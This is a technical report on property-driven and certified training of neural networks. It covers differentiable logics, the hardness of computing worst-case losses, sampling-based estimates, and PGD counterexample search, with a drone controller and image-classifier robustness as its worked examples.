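# Training Neural Networks on "For All Inputs in a Region": Sampling, Counterexample Search and Bound Propagation

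## From a "for all" statement to a number that training can reduce

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on a batch of examples, measures the discrepancy as a single number called the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. But many requirements apply to every input in a region. For example, an engineer may need a controller's output to stay below a limit for every sensor reading in some range. A range of real numbers contains infinitely many readings, so any data set leaves out nearly all of them.

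Property-driven training and certified training are two overlapping lines of research that put such "for all" requirements into the loss. Evaluating the requirement exactly at each training step is infeasible, so practitioners estimate it by sampling points at random, following gradients towards a violation, or computing bounds that hold over the whole region. These estimates err in different directions, which greatly affects what anyone can claim about the trained network.

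### A controller and an image classifier

The requirements all have the form "for every input x in a region R, the output f(x) satisfies a condition Q." The input region R is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate.

In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) train a small controller for a gliding drone that should descend along a straight line. The controller reads six quantities x (velocities, pitch angle, rate of pitching, position) and outputs f(x), a position for the centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193. One property requires the drone to pitch up whenever it is just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, which means f(x) ≤ 0.187 for every such state x. The box used to describe these states is a compromise, because some limits on one coordinate in the original specification depended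 on the value of another, and a box with constant limits cannot express that.

For an image classifier, the usual property is robustness. The network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. It is robust around an image with correct label y if y keeps the highest score for every change of at most ε per pixel. The region is again a box, here a cube around the image, trimmed to keep each pixel within its valid range. Each image has its own region, with one dimension per pixel, so the regions for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 dimensions.

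### Turning the condition into a loss

Q is either true or false, and a true-or-false value has no useful gradient. A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns a formula like Q into a property loss, a number that is positive when the input violates the property and zero or negative when the property holds there. The best-known set of rules is DL2, by Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*:

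- t ≤ t′ becomes max(t − t′, 0)
- "A and B" becomes loss(A) + loss(B)
- "A or B" becomes loss(A) × loss(B)

The drone's limit becomes the loss max(f(x) − 0.187, 0), which is 0.003 for an output of 0.190. Another property of the same drone requires an intermediate output, 0.184 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.19. This joins two inequalities with "and", so its loss is the sum max(0.184 − f(x), 0) + max(f(x) − 0.19, 0).

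An "or" comes up in ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. The networks score five possible advisories, and the highest score marks the worst choice. When the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, so its score must be lower than at least one of the other four. DL2 multiplies the penalties for these four comparisons, so the product is zero if any one of them is zero.

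DL2 losses are never negative, so a sum of them is zero only if every term is zero. A product is zero if any factor is zero. Fischer and colleagues can therefore prove that the loss is zero exactly when the input satisfies the formula. The size of a nonzero loss is much less informative. The product is 0.0001 if "clear of conflict" exceeds each of the other four scores by 0.1, and 16 if it exceeds each by 2.

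The overview table in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* mistakenly swaps DL2's rules for "and" and "or", listing the product under "and". The original paper adds the penalties for "and", as do *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). Under the misprinted rule, the drone's two-sided limit would become a product of two penalties. No output is both too low and too high, so at least one penalty is always zero. The loss would therefore be zero for every output, and the network would learn nothing from it.

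A signed variant keeps t − t′ without clipping it at zero and uses the maximum for "and" and the minimum for "or". A negative value then shows the margin left before a violation. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object that a theorem about a loss of exactly zero is of little use, since the loss never reaches zero in practice. The signed variant partly answers this objection because its loss can drop strictly below zero, and the property then holds at that input with a margin. A drawback, which Capucci and colleagues also describe, is that a maximum sends gradient into only one of its branches. When two conditions are violated, training therefore works only on the worse one, whereas DL2's sum works on both. For a single comparison, such as the drone's upper limit, the variants differ only in the clipping.

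Sign conventions vary across this literature. Fuzzy logics run from 0 for false to 1 for true. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) flips DL2 so that larger values are truer, which makes "for all" a minimum. In this report, larger values are always worse.

### "For all" becomes a maximum

If the region R held just three points, "for all" would be an "and" of three conditions, and under the signed rules its loss would be the largest of their three losses. Taking the maximum also works for a box with infinitely many points, because the property loss is at most zero everywhere in R exactly when its maximum over R is at most zero. That maximum is the worst-case loss. DL2's sum does not extend to such a box, because it would have to add up infinitely many penalties, so DL2 treats "for all" outside the logic, as a search for a bad input.

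Fischer and colleagues advise against using the logic to translate the whole implication ("if x is in the region, then Q"). The search for a counterexample would then have to minimise the sum of two terms, one for staying in the region and one for breaking Q. These terms have quite different magnitudes, and gradient methods tend to reduce one and neglect the other. The formula therefore omits the region, which instead serves as the range over which the maximum is taken.

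Write θ for the weights and ℓ for the property loss. Training then looks for the θ that minimises the average, over examples (x, y) in the data, of

prediction loss(x, y; θ) + λ · max { ℓ(x′; θ) : x′ in R(x) }.

The prediction loss is the usual one, and λ sets the weight of the property relative to it. R(x) is the region for example x. For a property like the one from ACAS Xu, R(x) is the same box for every example.

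λ is awkward to choose because a DL2 penalty depends on the units of the output. The drone's output never exceeds 0.193, so the penalty for exceeding the limit of 0.187 is at most 0.006, which an ordinary prediction loss could easily outweigh. Both papers by Flinkow and co-authors balance the loss terms with GradNorm, an algorithm that adjusts their weights during training.

The property term is also only a penalty, so the objective does not force it to zero, and lowering it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. For the drone property above, DL2 training raised the root-mean-square prediction error from about 0.00036 to 0.0012, on an output with a range of 0.012. The share of test cases in which a gradient search ended at a point satisfying the property rose from zero to 95.31%. The search still found a violation in the remaining cases.

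### Why training cannot compute the maximum exactly

Most networks in this literature use the ReLU unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. The problem would be easy if all units were purely linear. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reduces that case to optimising a linear function under linear constraints (a linear programme), which computers can do efficiently.

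Each ReLU is either on or off. Fixing which units are on makes the network linear again, so a linear programme can find the best point for that pattern. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this step to show that a correct guess of the pattern can be checked quickly. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. The drone controller, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, has up to 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Many of these cannot occur, and good solvers skip most of the rest, but no known method avoids exponential growth in general.

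There is strong reason to think no fast general method exists. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it is hard to decide whether f(x) ≤ t for every x in the region, even when f is a network with one hidden layer and one output. They start from the problem of deciding whether the nodes of a graph with positive and negative edge weights can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have positive total weight. That problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method for checking the network would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which researchers have found none in decades.

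The network that encodes this problem has one input per node. For each edge of weight w between nodes i and j, its output includes the term w · (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)), which equals w · |xᵢ − xⱼ|. When the inputs in one group are 1 and those in the other are 0, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Froese and colleagues show that if the output is positive at any input, some division has positive weight. Multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor, and a bias can shift the centre, so the problem remains hard even when the region is an arbitrarily small ball around any point.

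The question can still be hard when the network is heavily restricted. It is easier with a single hidden layer and few inputs, because m units divide a d-dimensional space into at most on the order of mᵈ linear pieces, a manageable number when d is two or three. For deep ReLU networks, however, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the question is NP-complete even with one input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer. It also shows that approximating the minimum output of such networks to within a certain fixed error is NP-hard, and the same holds for the maximum because the output's sign can be flipped. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves NP-completeness for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and other smooth units at six units per layer, in a version of the question that allows a small tolerance.

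These statements concern the worst networks of each kind. Verifiers, the programs that try to prove or refute a property of a finished network, settle many individual cases. But Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that hard cases often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. Training multiplies the computation needed. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a run of 100 passes, the length Flinkow and colleagues used, would need six million exact maximisations, each for slightly different weights from the one before. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) states that computing the exact worst-case loss is as hard as verification itself.

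### Estimates from below and from above

What training can afford is an estimate, and the useful ones have a known direction of error:

under-approximation ≤ worst-case loss ≤ over-approximation.

Evaluating the property loss at any point of the region gives an under-approximation of the maximum loss, because the maximum is at least as large as any single value. Random sampling does this, as does projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves towards inputs with a higher loss. Interval and linear bounds give over-approximations, because they enclose every output the network could produce on the region and usually some it could not. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the same distinction to sort training methods. Adversarial training, which trains on the inputs that an attack such as PGD finds, minimises an under-approximation,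 while certified training in its original form minimises an over-approximation.

The sign of an estimate supports a conclusion in only two of the four possible cases.

| Estimate of the worst-case loss | Zero or negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Under-approximation | nothing follows | the property fails, and the point is a counterexample |
| Over-approximation | the property holds throughout the region | nothing follows |

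The asymmetry carries over to training. Reducing an over-approximation to some value guarantees that the worst-case loss is no higher than that value. Reducing an under-approximation gives no such guarantee, because training may only have shifted the high losses to inputs that the search misses.

The table needs a loss whose threshold is zero. Robust image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which Melis and colleagues write as log(1 + Σ exp(fᵢ − f_y)), summing over the wrong classes i. This loss is always positive, so its sign doesn't show whether the classification is correct. Its threshold is log 2, about 0.693, because below that value the sum is less than 1 and every wrong score must be below the correct one. Checking the score differences directly is simpler, and it doesn't miss correct classifications where several wrong scores are close enough to the correct one to push the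 loss above log 2.

Many papers report the share of inputs that satisfy the property, and a method that underestimates the loss overestimates this share. Flinkow and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier and then tested whether its outputs moved by at most 0.05 when each pixel moved by up to 0.3. The condition held for 85.64% of the points when they tested one random point per test image, but for only 0.49% when they used PGD to find each point. Both figures are upper limits on the share of images for which the property holds throughout the region, since each failing point is a real counterexample, so the random figure was at least 85 percentage points too high. Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves the correct label throughout the region, can instead be too low, because images on which the verifier reaches no conclusion count as failures even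 if no counterexample exists. The meaning of "upper bound" in a paper therefore depends on whether it refers to the loss or the share.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1. There are four on/off patterns, few enough to go through.

- Both units on: f = 2x₁, which is at most 2 and reaches 2 wherever x₁ = 1.
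- Only the unit with x₁ + x₂ on: f = x₁ + x₂, at most 2.
- Only the unit with x₁ − x₂ on: f = x₁ − x₂, at most 2.
- Both off: f = 0.

The exact maximum is 2, and the network attains it along the whole right-hand edge of the square. Checking the corners confirms the maximum, because this f is convex and a convex function on a box has its maximum at a corner. The values of f at the corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0. This shortcut fails once a hidden unit has a negative output weight, which happens in almost any trained network.

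The property "f ≤ 2.5 everywhere on the square" is true. Its signed property loss is f − 2.5, and its worst-case loss is −0.5. The property "f ≤ 1.95 everywhere on the square" is false, with a worst-case loss of 0.05, but the violations lie only in a thin strip along the right-hand edge. The output is 1.9 at (0.95, 0), which satisfies the bound, and 2 at (1, 0), which violates it.

The later sections use each method to estimate this same number, 2. An estimate from below must exceed 1.95 to disprove the false property, and an estimate from above must be at most 2.5 to prove the true one.

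## Sampling points from the region

The simplest way to estimate the worst-case loss is to try some inputs. At each training step, a program:

1. draws n points at random from the input region
2. runs the network on them and computes the property loss at each point
3. combines the n losses into one number
4. differentiates this number with respect to the weights, multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the gradient of the prediction loss

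To sample a point from a box, a program draws each coordinate uniformly between its two limits. For a region that is not a box, such as the one in the drone's original specification, the program can draw points from a larger box that contains the region and discard those that fall outside the region.

Each step takes n forward passes (evaluations of the network), which can all run in parallel, and a backward pass through every point that contributes to the gradient. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. With 50 points, a step therefore takes as much computation as about 150 forward passes if every point contributes, and about 52 if only the worst one does. When the region is the same for every example, as in ACAS Xu, the whole batch can share one set of points. Robustness needs a separate set for each image, so with 50 points per image, one epoch on MNIST's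 60,000 images requires three million forward passes.

In the small network with two inputs, f exceeds 2 − s on a share s/4 + s²/16 of the square, for any s from 0 to 2. Setting s = 0.05 shows that the false property "f ≤ 1.95" fails on 1.27% of the square. A batch of 50 points misses this region with probability (1 − 0.0127)⁵⁰, or about 53%, and finding a violation with 99% probability takes 362 points. But training draws new points at every step, so sampling finds this violation quickly with two inputs. If the network hardly changed over ten steps, all ten batches of 50 would miss the region only about 0.2% of the time.

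### Maximum, mean and the range between them

The most direct way to combine the n losses is to take the largest, which gives the tightest under-approximation that the sampled values alone can support. But as with the signed rule for "and", only one point receives any gradient. Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023) warn in *logLTN* that a maximum can make a network overfit a single point in the batch and ignore the others, and that the result depends heavily on the starting weights. They are discussing the maximum as a way to evaluate "there exists", but the gradient behaves the same way when a maximum of losses stands for "for all".

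Taking the mean of the loss gives every point a gradient, but it measures the average violation rather than the worst one. In the small network, f averages 2/3 over the square, so the signed loss f − 1.95 averages about −1.28, even though the property is false. Clipping the loss at zero stops the satisfied points from cancelling out the violations. The average is then positive but only 0.0003, about 160 times smaller than the worst-case loss of 0.05. A network that broke the limit by 0.0003 at every point would have the same average. The mean of a clipped loss reaches zero only when the violations have no volume, so a perfect optimiser would still remove them. In practice, training stops short of zero, and the mean does not show whether the remaining loss is small everywhere or concentrated in one spot.

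Logic Tensor Networks, a framework for training networks to satisfy logical formulas, offer a range of options between the mean and the maximum. Each formula has a truth value between 0 and 1, and training pushes it towards 1. For n points with truth values a₁, …, aₙ, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, define the truth value of "for all" as

1 − ( ((1 − a₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − aₙ)ᵖ) / n )^(1/p), with p ≥ 1.

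Each 1 − aᵢ is an error, and the part after the minus sign is a generalised mean of the errors. It is the ordinary mean when p = 1 and the root-mean-square error when p = 2, and it approaches the largest error as p grows. In the small network, the clipped loss max(f − 1.95, 0) lies between 0 and 0.05, so it can serve as the error. Its generalised mean over the whole square is:

| p | Generalised mean of the violation |
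|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.046 |
| limit as p grows | 0.05 |

The value of p also determines how much each point contributes to the gradient. If eᵢ is the error at point i and M is the generalised mean, the point's weight in the gradient is (1/n)(eᵢ/M)ᵖ⁻¹. The weights are equal when p = 1, proportional to the error when p = 2, and almost entirely on the worst points when p is large. Badreddine and colleagues describe p as a way to allow for outliers in the data. This makes sense for a rule with exceptions, such as "birds fly", but for a safety limit the outliers are the violations that training is supposed to remove.

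They also warn that gradients can explode when all the errors approach zero, because the p-th root is infinitely steep at zero. The weight in the formula above never exceeds 1, but software computes it by multiplying a huge factor by a tiny one, and this product is undefined when every error is exactly zero. They avoid this by multiplying every truth value by a number slightly below 1, so that no error reaches zero.

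Generalised means never exceed the largest sampled loss, so they remain under-approximations of the worst case. Some other smooth substitutes for the maximum can exceed it. LogSumExp, (1/α) · log(Σ exp(αℓᵢ)), can exceed the largest of n losses by up to log(n)/α. Its result may lie above or below the worst-case loss, so neither its sign nor its size supports any conclusion about that loss. *logLTN* uses LogMeanExp, which divides the sum by n before taking the logarithm and stays at or below the maximum. For "for all" it uses the mean of the logarithms of the truth values. Unlike a sum, this mean does not give the property more weight when the batch is larger, but it is still an average over inputs.

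If a batch contains no violation, every clipped loss is zero, so the gradient is zero whichever aggregate is used. In the small network, this happens in 53% of batches of 50 points. Training on the maximum of the signed losses still lowers the highest output in such a batch, even though that output already satisfies the property.

### From a finite batch to the whole region

In Logic Tensor Networks, a variable stands for a finite list of values, so "for all x" covers only the listed points. A list can include every element of a finite set, such as the video frames that formulas quantify over in *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026), but not every point in a box of real numbers. Ślusarz and colleagues criticised this restriction, arguing that a differentiable logic should account for the probability distribution behind the data.

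Schellhorn and Mossakowski (2026), in *NeSyCat*, remove the restriction by replacing the average with an integral. If a(x) is the truth value at x and μ is a probability distribution over the region, "for all" becomes

1 − ( ∫ (1 − a(x))ᵖ dμ(x) )^(1/p).

The generalised means in the table above are integrals of this kind, with μ uniform over the square. As p grows, the integral approaches the largest error, excluding errors on a set of probability zero. This exclusion makes no difference for a continuous network and a uniform distribution.

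The extension defines the integral that sampling estimates but does not make it easier to compute. Schellhorn and Mossakowski note that an infinite domain makes sampling unavoidable. They expect sampled values to converge to the integral in their general framework but do not prove it. For a single quantifier with a fixed p, convergence follows from the law of large numbers. Convergence can be slow when p is large, because a few rare points dominate the integral. With p = 100, the exact value for the small network is 0.046, but 53% of batches of 50 points would give an estimate of zero.

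### How dimension hides violations

Suppose a network outputs the average of its 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its maximum output is 1, when every input is 1. But at a random point, positive and negative inputs almost cancel. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√(3 × 784), or about 0.02, and the best of a million uniform samples is only about 0.10. Sampling only the corners of the box, where each input is −1 or 1, raises this to about 0.17. The property "the output stays below 0.5" is false, but it fails on less than one part in 10⁴² of the box. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables.

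Sampling becomes difficult when many coordinates must change together to reach the maximum. For a linear function with weights w₁, …, w_d, the maximum over the box is Σ|wᵢ|, while the standard deviation at random points is √(Σwᵢ²/3). The ratio of the maximum to the standard deviation is √(3d) if the weights are all equal, which is about 48 for 784 inputs, but only √3 if a single weight is nonzero. High dimension alone therefore does not cause the problem. If the small network had 782 extra inputs that it ignored, "f ≤ 1.95" would still fail on 1.27% of the region, and sampling would work as well as before.

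*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a similar result for classifiers. Suppose the nearest point with a different label is at Euclidean distance r, and the boundary between the two labels is flat. A step of length t in a random direction moves the input towards or away from the boundary by only about t/√d, because a random unit vector has a component of about 1/√d in any fixed direction. Random noise must therefore have a length of about r√d to change the label, which is 28r for an MNIST image (d = 784). *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already found the √d factor for linear classifiers.

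The 2016 theorem also covers curved boundaries, provided the boundary between each relevant pair of classes is smooth and nearly flat. For a single random direction, a ball with a radius of at least 5d times the distance r must fit against the boundary from either side without crossing it. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their boundaries have corners and do not strictly meet these conditions. The theorem concerns one fixed input and holds with high probability over the random direction, up to constants that span a wide range because some directions are almost parallel to the boundary.

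The prediction nevertheless fits real networks well. Fawzi and colleagues tested it by picking a random subspace of m dimensions and searching for the smallest change within it that altered the label. The predicted length is r√(d/m). For four image classifiers and values of m down to a hundredth of d, the measured length was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. These tests combined random directions with a search, so they did not directly test pure noise. They do suggest that a little searching helps a great deal, since with m = d/100 the change needs to be only ten times as long as the smallest change in the full input space.

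*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) bounds the probability that a point drawn uniformly from a ball falls on the far side of a flat boundary. If the ball has radius R and the boundary lies at distance r from its centre, this probability is at most ½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2), where d is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ when R = 2r and about 1% when R = 10r.

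They also tested trained networks on images for which they had already found a successful adversarial change. For each image, they took the smallest such change and tried 2,000 random changes of up to a given multiple of its length. On Fashion-MNIST, whose clothing images have 784 pixels each, at least one random change succeeded for 0.09% of these images at twice the length, 13.35% at five times and 57.43% at ten times (medians over pairs of classes). For two networks trained on ImageNet, whose inputs have about 150,000 dimensions, the figures at ten times the length were 2.5% and 1.4%. The flat-boundary bound would allow at most about 0.01% on Fashion-MNIST at five times the length, so either the boundaries there are far from flat or the attack often missed the smallest change.

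The same effect weakens training. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained MNIST classifiers on images with random changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Under a PGD attack of the same size, accuracy was 5.23%, compared with 0.01% after ordinary training and 94.45% after training on PGD's counterexamples. Sutton and colleagues found that adding noise during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, did little to reduce vulnerability and caused a large drop in accuracy. Robey and colleagues saw almost no drop on the same data, perhaps because their noise was smaller.

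### What a sample without violations establishes

Sampling can support a guarantee about volume. Suppose the weights are fixed and the property fails on a share v of the region. The chance that N independent uniform samples all satisfy it is (1 − v)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−vN). If v were larger than ln(1/δ)/N, this chance would be below δ. After N samples without a violation, one can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

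v ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a thousand samples with no violations limit the violating share to 0.3%. This limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, and the test needs only the network's outputs. The confidence describes the test procedure, which would find no violations less than 5% of the time if the violating share exceeded the limit.

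The bound cannot show that a property holds for all inputs. For the averaging network, a million samples with no violations would establish with 95% confidence that "the output stays below 0.5" fails on at most three millionths of the box. This is correct, since the real share is below 10⁻⁴², but the property is still false.

Samples can prove a property if we also know how fast the output can change. The slope of the small network never exceeds 2, and every point of the square lies within 0.71 of one of the four points (±0.5, ±0.5). The largest output at these points is 1, so the output cannot exceed about 1 + 2 × 0.71 = 2.42 anywhere in the square. Four evaluations are therefore enough to prove "f ≤ 2.5". But the proof requires a sound limit on the slope and points that cover the whole region, and with 784 inputs the same grid would have 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶.

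The volume bound also requires the samples to be independent of the weights. Training samples don't meet this requirement, because training adjusts the weights to satisfy the property at those samples. A sufficiently flexible network could satisfy the property at all N samples and violate it almost everywhere in between. Drawing new samples after training restores independence. If these reveal a violation and the engineer retrains, the next test needs new samples. Repeated tests also increase the total chance of error. To keep it at most δ, the engineer can plan for at most k tests and use δ/k in each.

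For convex problems, the scenario theorem gives a guarantee without a second set of samples. The theorem comes from control theory and is associated with Campi and Garatti. It applies when one minimises a convex cost over d parameters, subject to a constraint that is convex in these parameters for every input x. One draws N inputs, imposes the constraint at each of them and solves the resulting problem exactly. If

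N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε,

then with confidence 1 − δ the solution violates the constraint on at most a share ε of the region. (Here d counts parameters rather than inputs, and ε is a share of the volume rather than a change per pixel.) The theorem works because at most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution of such a problem. Removing the others would not change it, so they act much like fresh test points.

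Training only a linear output layer can be a convex problem, but training a whole neural network is not, because the output is not a convex function of all the weights. If a controller has 32 units in its last hidden layer and the earlier layers stay fixed, the output is linear in 33 parameters, and an upper limit on it is a convex constraint. For ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, the scenario theorem then requires 9,364 samples. Testing a finished network with fresh samples requires only 1,382 for the same guarantee, and it works for any network. Since a computer can draw as many points from a box as needed, a fresh test is usually the better choice. The scenario theorem is more useful when samples are hard to obtain, for instance because each requires a physical measurement. A 2026 experiment, described in the discussion of region splitting, compared training on scenario samples directly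 with training on bounds.

### Asking for most inputs instead of all

Sampling can limit the volume of violations, so one option is to make that limit the training goal. Robey and colleagues call a classifier probabilistically robust at an image if at most a fraction ρ of the allowed changes to the image make it predict the wrong label. Their training objective replaces the worst-case loss with the lowest level that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the region. For f in the small network, the corresponding level is about 1.81 at ρ = 5%, so the property "f ≤ 1.95" passes. At ρ = 1%, the level is about 1.96, so the property fails.

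The level that replaces the maximum is hard to optimise, so training uses an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst share ρ of the region. This average is called conditional value at risk in finance. For the small network, it is about 1.90 at ρ = 5% and 1.98 at ρ = 1%. It is still an under-approximation of the maximum loss.

The algorithm keeps a threshold α for each image. In each of T inner steps, it draws M random changes to the image and raises α if more than a fraction ρ of the losses reach α, or lowers it if fewer do. It then updates the weights using only the losses above α. Each image requires M × T forward passes and a backward pass through the samples above the threshold. M must be well above 1/ρ for the worst fraction ρ to contain more than about one sample.

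Their results on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, show this objective's trade-offs. DALE, another adversarial training method, did best on the middle measure among the alternatives they tested.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unchanged images | Images with the correct label for at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
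| Random changes | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method lowers ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point, compared with ten for PGD training. On its own measure, it scores 5.65 points higher than DALE. Its advantage is smaller on MNIST, where it scores 98.54% and PGD training scores 98.34%.

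Robey and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for requiring correct outputs for most changes rather than all. For two overlapping Gaussian clouds of data and changes within a Euclidean ball, they compare the error of the best linear classifier under their definition with the lowest possible ordinary error. As the dimension d grows, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but does not shrink for ρ = 0. This is the dimension effect again, since most changes hardly move the input towards the boundary and the classifier can tolerate them with little extra error.

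They also show that learning to be robust to most changes can take far fewer training examples than learning to be robust to all of them. This advantage does not hold for every family of classifiers. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) measure a family's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, ordinary learning succeeds with enough data. But for every ρ, they construct a family with a VC dimension of at most 1 from which no learning rule can reliably pick a probabilistically robust member, however much data it has.

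Whether it is enough to satisfy the property on most of the region depends on where the inputs come from. If the changes are independent random noise in each sensor or pixel, violations that fill a small fraction of the region cause few failures, and training for the worst case may reduce accuracy unnecessarily. An attacker, however, searches for the violations. The probabilistically robust classifier kept only 0.71% accuracy under PGD, so nearly every image had a change within the allowed range that led to a wrong classification.

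Rare points can matter even without an attacker. If the 784 inputs of the averaging network are changes in pixel brightness, brightening the whole image by half the allowed amount raises the output to 0.5. This is an ordinary change in lighting, but independent noise in each pixel would practically never produce it. A controller's actions influence which states it reaches next, so it may keep returning to a small set of states that uniform sampling almost never draws.

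## Searching for counterexamples by gradient

A backward pass can compute the gradient of the property loss with respect to the input as well as the weights. The input gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises. Random sampling does not use this gradient, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) follows it while staying inside the region. Despite its name, PGD ascends the property loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative of that loss.

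For a box with lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ, a training step with PGD goes as follows:

1. Draw a starting point x at random from the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the property loss with respect to x, and keep only the sign of each coordinate (+1, −1 or 0).
3. Move each coordinate by η(uᵢ − lᵢ) in the direction of its sign, where η is a fraction such as 0.1.
4. Set any coordinate that has left its range to the limit it crossed. This is the projection.
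5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken k steps.
6. Do the same from other starting points (restarts), and keep the point with the highest loss from any run.
7. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point with respect to the weights, multiply it by λ, add the gradient of the prediction loss and update the weights.

The scaling in step 3 matters when coordinates have different units. One of the drone's properties covers a pitch range 0.039 wide and a vertical position range 4 metres wide. A step of 0.1 in every coordinate would overshoot the whole pitch range but take 40 steps to cross the vertical one. With scaling and η = 0.1, ten steps cross both. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses PGD to train image classifiers, where a single step size works because every pixel may change by the same amount.

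Keeping only the sign makes the step independent of the gradient's size. For the network that averages 784 inputs, each coordinate of the gradient is 1/784, so steps proportional to the gradient could be tiny. From any starting point, at most ten signed steps with η = 0.1 reach the corner where every input is 1. The output there is 1, compared with about 0.10 for the best of a million random samples.

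In the small network with two inputs, η = 0.1 moves a coordinate by 0.2 per step. At (0.2, 0.1) both units are on and the gradient is (2, 0), so x₁ rises and reaches the right-hand edge in four steps, where the output is 2. At (−0.5, 0.8) only the unit with x₁ + x₂ is on and the gradient is (1, 1), so the search reaches the corner (1, 1) in eight steps, where the output is also 2. Either run disproves "f ≤ 1.95", but neither can prove "f ≤ 2.5" because the search under-approximates the maximum.

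### Settings and cost

Each search step takes a forward and a backward pass. With k = 20 and a single start, training takes roughly 15 to 22 times as much computation as ordinary training, depending on whether the software skips the weight gradients during the search. Restarts multiply the computation needed for the search. They can run in parallel, but the steps within each run must be done in order.

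The step size η should be large enough that kη is at least 1, or the search may be unable to cross the box, but large steps can jump over a narrow peak. In their comparison of differentiable logics, Flinkow and colleagues therefore used Auto-PGD, a variant by Croce and Hein that adjusts the step size according to how the loss changes. They still had to choose the number of steps and restarts, and trained with 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 restarts. For testing, they doubled the number of steps to make the search stronger.

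Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts until the loss levelled off. The final points were about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, but accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried.

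This is good evidence about image classifiers and cross-entropy, a loss that keeps some slope even when the classification is correct. It provides little evidence about property losses that become exactly flat.

### Updating the weights at the worst point

Step 7 treats the point found as fixed, although the worst point can move as the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the region is closed and bounded, the loss and its gradient with respect to the weights θ are continuous, and a single point x* attains the maximum. The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights then equals the gradient of ℓ(x*; θ) with x* held fixed. The movement of x* has no first-order effect because no small move away from the maximum raises the loss at a nonzero rate.

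If several points tie for the maximum, the worst-case loss can have a kink, where it has no single gradient. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the theorem for this case. If the loss is convex in the weights, the possible slopes (the subdifferential) are the gradients at all the tied points and every weighted average of them.

The small network has such a tie. Let its output weights vary, so that

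f = w₁ · ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + w₂ · ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

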